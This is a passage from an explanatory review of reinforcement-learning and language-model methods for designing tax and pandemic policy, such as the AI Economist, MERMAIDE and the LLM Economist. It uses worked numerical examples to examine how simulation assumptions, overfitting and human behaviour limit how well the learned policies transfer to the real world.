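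But the workers can respond only as their goals, abilities and available actions allow, and the designers chose all of these. For example, in the one-step economy that Zheng and colleagues used to check their method, the disutility of working l hours is proportional to l^3.5. An exponent of k produces an elasticity of 1/(k − 1), which is 0.4 when k is 3.5. If the designers had chosen 5, the elasticity would have been 0.25, and a government that wants only revenue, as in the opening example, would set a tax of 80%. If they had chosen 2, the elasticity would have been 1 and the tax 50%. The workers' adaptation can't correct a wrong exponent, because they adapt perfectly in both cases.

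The workers are also rational. Zheng and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly. However, the network that controls the workers trains on about a million runs of ten tax years, whereas a person might file fifty tax returns in her life. Small departures from rationality can also matter more to the government than to the person who makes them. The elasticity of 0.25 in the opening example follows if a taxpayer with income z has utility (1 − t)·z − z⁵/5. At a rate of 80%, her best income is 0.67. If she earns 0.60 instead, her utility falls by only 2.4%, so she has little reason to notice the mistake, but the government loses 10% of its revenue from her.

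The actions available to simulated workers also matter. Workers in the simulation can't hide income from the planner. Suppose real people work as the simulated ones do, with an elasticity of 0.25, but declare only a share (1 − t)^0.75 of what they earn, where t is the tax rate. Declared income is then proportional to (1 − t)^0.25 × (1 − t)^0.75 = 1 − t, so the elasticity that matters for revenue is 1.

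Elsewhere in the article, Zheng and colleagues caution that their simulation leaves out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face, and that nobody should apply its conclusions to the real world. They add that experts from many fields would have to help decide how realistic a simulation must be before governments could use it.

### Human players under a learned tax

The 2020 preprint describes an experiment that tested a learned tax on people. Zheng and colleagues recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players first had to complete practice games without information about taxes, which produced a pool of about 300 people who knew the rules. They then played a version of Gather-Trade-Build in groups of four, with each player controlling one worker.

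Each group played one game under each of four tax systems, in random order: no taxes, the US rates, rates from Saez's formula, and the learned Camelback schedule, which taxes middle incomes most heavily. Each game lasted five minutes and was divided into ten equal tax years. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, which depended on the coins they kept and the labour they spent. They earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

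The game differed from the simulation in several ways.

- Players couldn't trade. Zheng and colleagues tried several trading screens and found none that people could use well enough.
- Moving and gathering cost no labour, and building a house cost half as much again as in the simulation.
- The screen showed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax year.
- People earned less than the simulated workers, so Zheng and colleagues divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.
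- The Camelback rates stayed the same throughout, while the planner in the simulation could change its rates every year.

This test was easier than it appears because the screen displayed profitable houses. A main question in moving from simulated workers to people is whether people will work out their best response to a tax, and the display gave them much of the answer. Zheng and colleagues report that the display reduced the variation between games. Dividing the brackets by three also required data on how much people earned in the game. A government introducing a new tax would have no such data on how people would behave under it.

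The experiment ran in two batches. Zheng and colleagues excluded games in which the four players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, because players in those games had often disconnected or stopped moving.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games left out | 6 | 8 |
| Measure reported | Equality times productivity | Welfare weighted towards the poor |
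| Camelback compared with Saez | About equal | Significantly higher |
| Camelback compared with US rates | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Camelback compared with no taxes | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

In the simulation, the learned tax beat Saez's formula by 16% on equality times productivity, but that lead disappeared with people. The planner may have overfitted to simulated workers, but the game also removed trade and yearly changes in rates, and the simulated gain may have depended on both. Still, a tax schedule designed without any data about people did about as well as the established formula, which is better than the opening example would suggest.

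The significant lead in the second batch is encouraging but needs to be replicated. Each batch has results for only one of the two measures, so neither batch confirms the other. Excluding games with low earnings is also risky because taxes affect earnings, so a tax that discouraged work would have some of its worst games left out. In the first batch, the statistical test counted each participant separately, although the four players in a game share a single value of equality times productivity. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

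Zheng and colleagues also chose the Camelback tax schedule from several learned schedules that had done well in simulation. They mention that planners with more random behaviour transferred less well to people, which suggests that they tested more than one schedule on human players. If so, some of Camelback's success may come from picking the schedule that suited those players.

Some people also did things that the simulated workers had not learned to do, such as using their houses to block others from wood and stone, or trapping them in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trade may explain part of this, because a simulated worker who blocked others would also lose the chance to trade with them. The researchers write that they do not endorse using the schedule in a real economy.

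### A pandemic policy fitted to data

Fitting the simulation to real data is another way to narrow the gap. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) does this for the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The planner is the federal government, which chooses a daily payment of $0 to $55 per person. The agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which choose how strict to make their public health rules on a ten-level scale. Federal payments soften the economic damage from strict rules, so they can lead a state to choose stricter ones.

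Each government maximises a weighted sum of a health index H, which falls with deaths, and an economic index E, which rises with output:

F = α·H + (1 − α)·E.

Trott and colleagues set α for each government to the value at which its actual policies scored best. In the simulation, the rate at which the disease spreads in a state is a linear function of how strict the state's rules were 29 days earlier, and unemployment depends on past changes in strictness.

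The model was fitted to data from 2020 and checked against the first four months of 2021. It reproduced the broad course of events but left most of the variation in deaths unexplained. It explained 80% of the variation in unemployment for 2020 and 54% for the 2021 period. For deaths, the figures were 39% and 35%.

The learned policies started out stricter than the real ones and relaxed sooner. In the simulation they led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. Federal welfare rose by 4.7%, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 state-level governments. The learned federal policy paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. But when Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight that the federal government's objective gave to health relative to the economy, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion. The recommended spending therefore depends heavily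 on this weight, which data can't determine.

The comparison with real governments is also uneven. Trott and colleagues trained the policies on a simulation that used data from the whole of 2020, then applied them from March 2020. Governors had to act in March without knowing what would happen during the rest of the year. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the later data as a substitute for expert knowledge and experience.

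To see whether the policies had overfitted, the researchers changed the simulation after training. They made unemployment and the spread of the disease respond more or less strongly to strict rules. The learned policies still outperformed the real ones in most combinations, and lost their lead only when both responses were far from their fitted values. This is good evidence that moderate errors in the two fitted values would not ruin the result.

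The test doesn't cover errors in the form of the model. In the simulation, the disease never crosses a state border, and a given level of strictness always has the same effect. Trott and colleagues note that people may tire of restrictions, so that a second lockdown works less well than the first. The model doesn't represent the people who obey or ignore the rules as agents. Their behaviour appears only in the fitted link between strictness and the spread of the disease, which comes from 2020, when they lived under the real policies. The Lucas critique applies directly to that link. The 2021 check can't rule the problem out, because it also used the policies that governments followed, not the learned ones.

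The policies themselves show one sign of overfitting. Trott and colleagues used a simple type of policy, in which each observed quantity has a weight that makes a given level of strictness more or less likely. Most of the weights make sense, such as those that favour stricter rules when infections rise. But the policies also relax strongly as time passes, whatever the state of the pandemic. This suits a simulation in which vaccines always arrive in January 2021, but it could be disastrous if they arrived a year later. The policy is simple enough that a designer can find the weight on time and remove it, as Trott and colleagues suggest. They do not endorse the policies for real use.

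### Training for more than one kind of person

If designers don't know how people will behave, they can train the planner on many kinds of simulated people. Engineers call this domain randomisation and use it to train robots in simulations with varied friction and lighting before using them in the real world. In worst-case training, the program instead searches for the simulated people for whom the policy works worst and improves it for them. Trott and colleagues recommended both methods, along with changing the agents' rewards during training, but tested none of them.

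The opening example shows what such methods could achieve. Suppose the planner knows only that the elasticity is either 0.25 or 1.

| How the planner chooses | Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.25 | Revenue if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains only on e = 0.25 | 80% | 0.535 | 0.160 |
| Trains on both, equally often | 68% | 0.511 | 0.218 |
| Maximises the worst result | 50% | 0.420 | 0.250 |

Training on both populations lowers revenue by 4% if the original guess was right and raises it by 36% if it was wrong. That is a small loss for the protection, which covers only the cases that the designer included. If the true elasticity were 2, the 68% rate would raise 0.070, less than half of the 0.148 that the best rate would raise.

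Worst-case training has the opposite weakness, because a single extreme case can determine the policy. If training also includes an elasticity of 4, the worst-case rate falls from 50% to 20%, and revenue from people with an elasticity of 0.25 drops from 0.42 to 0.19. Somebody still has to decide which elasticities are plausible enough to include, and this decision matters as much as the choice of a single elasticity did.

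Brero and colleagues' experiment with price ceilings gives some evidence that varied training helps, since the ceiling they trained partly on random prices still worked when sellers' costs rose.

Another remedy is to simulate people who make mistakes or care about more than money. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) cites early evidence from Pardoe and colleagues (2006), who designed auctions for bidders who adapt and who dislike losses more than they value equal gains. Auctions that adjusted their own learning method did better with such bidders, and still worked when the mix of bidders changed slowly.

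A worst-case calculation can also allow for people's mistakes. Suppose again that taxpayers have an elasticity of 0.25, but that each may settle for any income that brings her utility within 0.01 of the best she could get. At a tax rate of 80%, revenue could then fall from 0.535 to 0.42. The rate that maximizes worst-case revenue is about 72%, which guarantees 0.434 and collects 0.524 if everybody chooses perfectly. Lowering the rate helps because people who keep more of each extra dollar lose more from a mistake of a given size. The gain is small in this example because the planner can do little about mistakes that barely reduce people's utility.

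### Learning about people after the policy starts

A government can also correct its policy once it sees how people respond. In the opening example, one year at the 80% rate would be enough. The planner expects a reported income of 0.67 and sees 0.20, which is what people with an elasticity of 1 would report. The planner can then cut the rate to 50%. This works so quickly only because the formula for income is exactly right and nothing else affects income.

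MERMAIDE trains a planner to make such corrections without being given the formula. The planner's goal is to get a single agent to choose a particular action, and it can change the agent's rewards at a cost. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a government that uses taxes and subsidies to encourage consumers to buy environmentally clean goods. The planner observes the agent's choices, but not the agent's reward for each choice or how the agent learns.

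The system uses a neural network called the world model to predict the agent's next choice from the agent's past choices and the planner's past interventions. A second network uses that prediction to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. Its training uses meta-learning, which draws on many different agents to find starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new one. The planner should then need only a little experience with each new agent.

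Banerjee and colleagues first tried meta-learning without a world model in a game with a known solution. The agent receives u if it cooperates and 1 − u if it refuses. The planner gains 1 if the agent cooperates and can pay 0.75 to make cooperation more attractive. It should pay only when u is below 1/2, because otherwise the agent cooperates anyway. After one practice round with a new agent, a planner trained by meta-learning followed this rule, while one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did not. When the planner observed u with random error, it needed much more training.

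The main experiment used agents that choose among ten options 200 times and learn which gives the best rewards. Fifteen agents were used for training and ten others, with different rewards, for testing. The planner scored a point whenever the agent chose the planner's preferred option, with a deduction for intervening. The table shows average scores for planners trained on agents that choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise pick the option that has given the best rewards so far.

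| Planner | Tested on agents 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 54 | 22 |
| Meta-learning only | 122 | 58 | 12 |
| World model only | 115 | 70 | 38 |
| MERMAIDE, no practice with the new agent | 133 | 86 | 37 |
| MERMAIDE, one practice run | 138 | 85 | 37 |

MERMAIDE did best or nearly best in every column, but its score still fell sharply as the agents became less like those in training. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because an agent that chooses at random half of the time can pick the preferred option at most about 110 times, compared with 182 for an agent that chooses at random 10% of the time. But MERMAIDE's score also fell as a share of these limits, from 76% to 34%, ignoring costs.

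Practice with the new agent added almost nothing in these cases, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training. Practice helped more with agents that use a learning rule called UCB, which favours options they have not tried often. In one test with them, a practice run raised the score from 103 to 129. The world model mattered most when training agents were erratic. After training on agents that chose at random half the time, planners without a world model did no better than planners that never intervened, even when the new agents were more predictable.

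A practice run is harder to arrange for a government, because real taxpayers remember the trial and some of them lose money in it. In the experiment, the agent forgets everything after the run and starts again, so the planner's mistakes don't carry over. Banerjee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

The agents also do not consider how their choices will affect the planner's later decisions, whereas a patient buyer may refuse a fair price today to get a lower one tomorrow. In the opening example, people with an elasticity of 0.25 who knew that the government was still learning could report an income of 0.20 for one year. The government would mistake them for people with an elasticity of 1 and cut the rate from 80% to 50%. A policy that adapts to behaviour depends less on the simulation, but unlike a fixed policy, it gives people a reason to mislead the planner.

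### Simulated people built from language models

Simulated workers might behave more like people if they started with some knowledge of people. Language models are trained on a lot of text about work, money and taxes, and a designer can tell them to act as a teacher or an entrepreneur. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tax simulation in which both the workers and the planner are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

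The simulation has up to 100 workers. Karten and colleagues drew the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to US census data on incomes in 2023, and gave each worker a short biography. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that high taxes punish success. At each step, a worker chooses how many hours to work, between 0 and 100 a week. A tax year lasts 128 steps, after which the planner may raise or lower each tax rate by at most 20 percentage points. The workers share the tax revenue equally.

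During the simulation, the language models learn without being retrained, using text that the program adds to their instructions, such as past results and the best tax schedule so far. Karten and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning. The planner reached 84.9% of the best known welfare when instructed both to try new rates and to settle on those that had worked, but only 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

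The workers receive advice too. In one example, the program's advice is to work more than 10 hours because working less has lowered the worker's utility. A worker that follows such advice gradually approaches the hours that maximise a formula written by the designers. In the version with fully rational workers, the disutility of work is a power of hours worked, as in the AI Economist's one-step economy. The exponent again largely determines how strongly workers respond to taxes, and the language model's knowledge of people has little influence.

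The other version gives the biographies more influence. Each worker reads its tax situation and decides whether it is satisfied. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that one badly chosen tax bracket halves a worker's utility. The example entrepreneur, with an income of about $180,000, is satisfied because it keeps 68% of its next dollar and wanted at least 65%.

In this second version, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US rates. Much of that gain could come from the satisfaction rule. If every worker went from dissatisfied to satisfied, their halved utilities would double, and welfare would rise by 100% without any change in work or income. The 93% is therefore a poor measure of how much better off people would be under the new tax.

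According to the paper's summary, the planner improved welfare relative to Saez's solutions, but in the experiments it did worse. In the version with satisfaction, a schedule that Karten and colleagues label Saez raised welfare by 114% over the US rates, more than the planner's schedule did. They found it by searching for improvements near the planner's schedule, not by applying Saez's formula. In the version with rational workers and three tax brackets, they did use the formula, again starting from the planner's schedule, and the result also beat the planner's. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10 to 35% of the Saez results across both versions, which is respectable for a small model that only reads text.

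Karten and colleagues also let workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new tax schedule. They argue that voting weakens the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting does let a society drop a bad tax, but the simulation still predicts how people respond to each tax from the same formulas and biographies, so changing the planner does not correct a wrong prediction.

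Matching census data also doesn't show that simulated workers respond to taxes as real people do. Suppose two populations both earn 1 on average at the current tax rate of 20%, one with an elasticity of 0.25 and the other with an elasticity of 1. Census data from that year would look the same for both. If the rate rose to 50%, the first population would earn 0.89 and the second 0.63. Distinguishing them would require data from people who faced different rates. Karten and colleagues did not compare their workers' responses with those of real people. They list other limits: skills never change, a different language model might give different results, and the biographies do not fully capture how traits such as age and occupation go together.

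Simulated choices are easier to compare with human ones in auctions, where researchers can run the same game with people and with language models. The 2025 study of language-model bidders mentioned earlier found that differences between auction formats followed the same order for both. That would help a designer who wants to know which of two formats raises more money, but a tax planner needs to know the size of a response as well as its direction. Both populations in the opening example earn less as taxes rise, so the government could not choose between rates of 80% and 50% using a language model that reproduced only this pattern.
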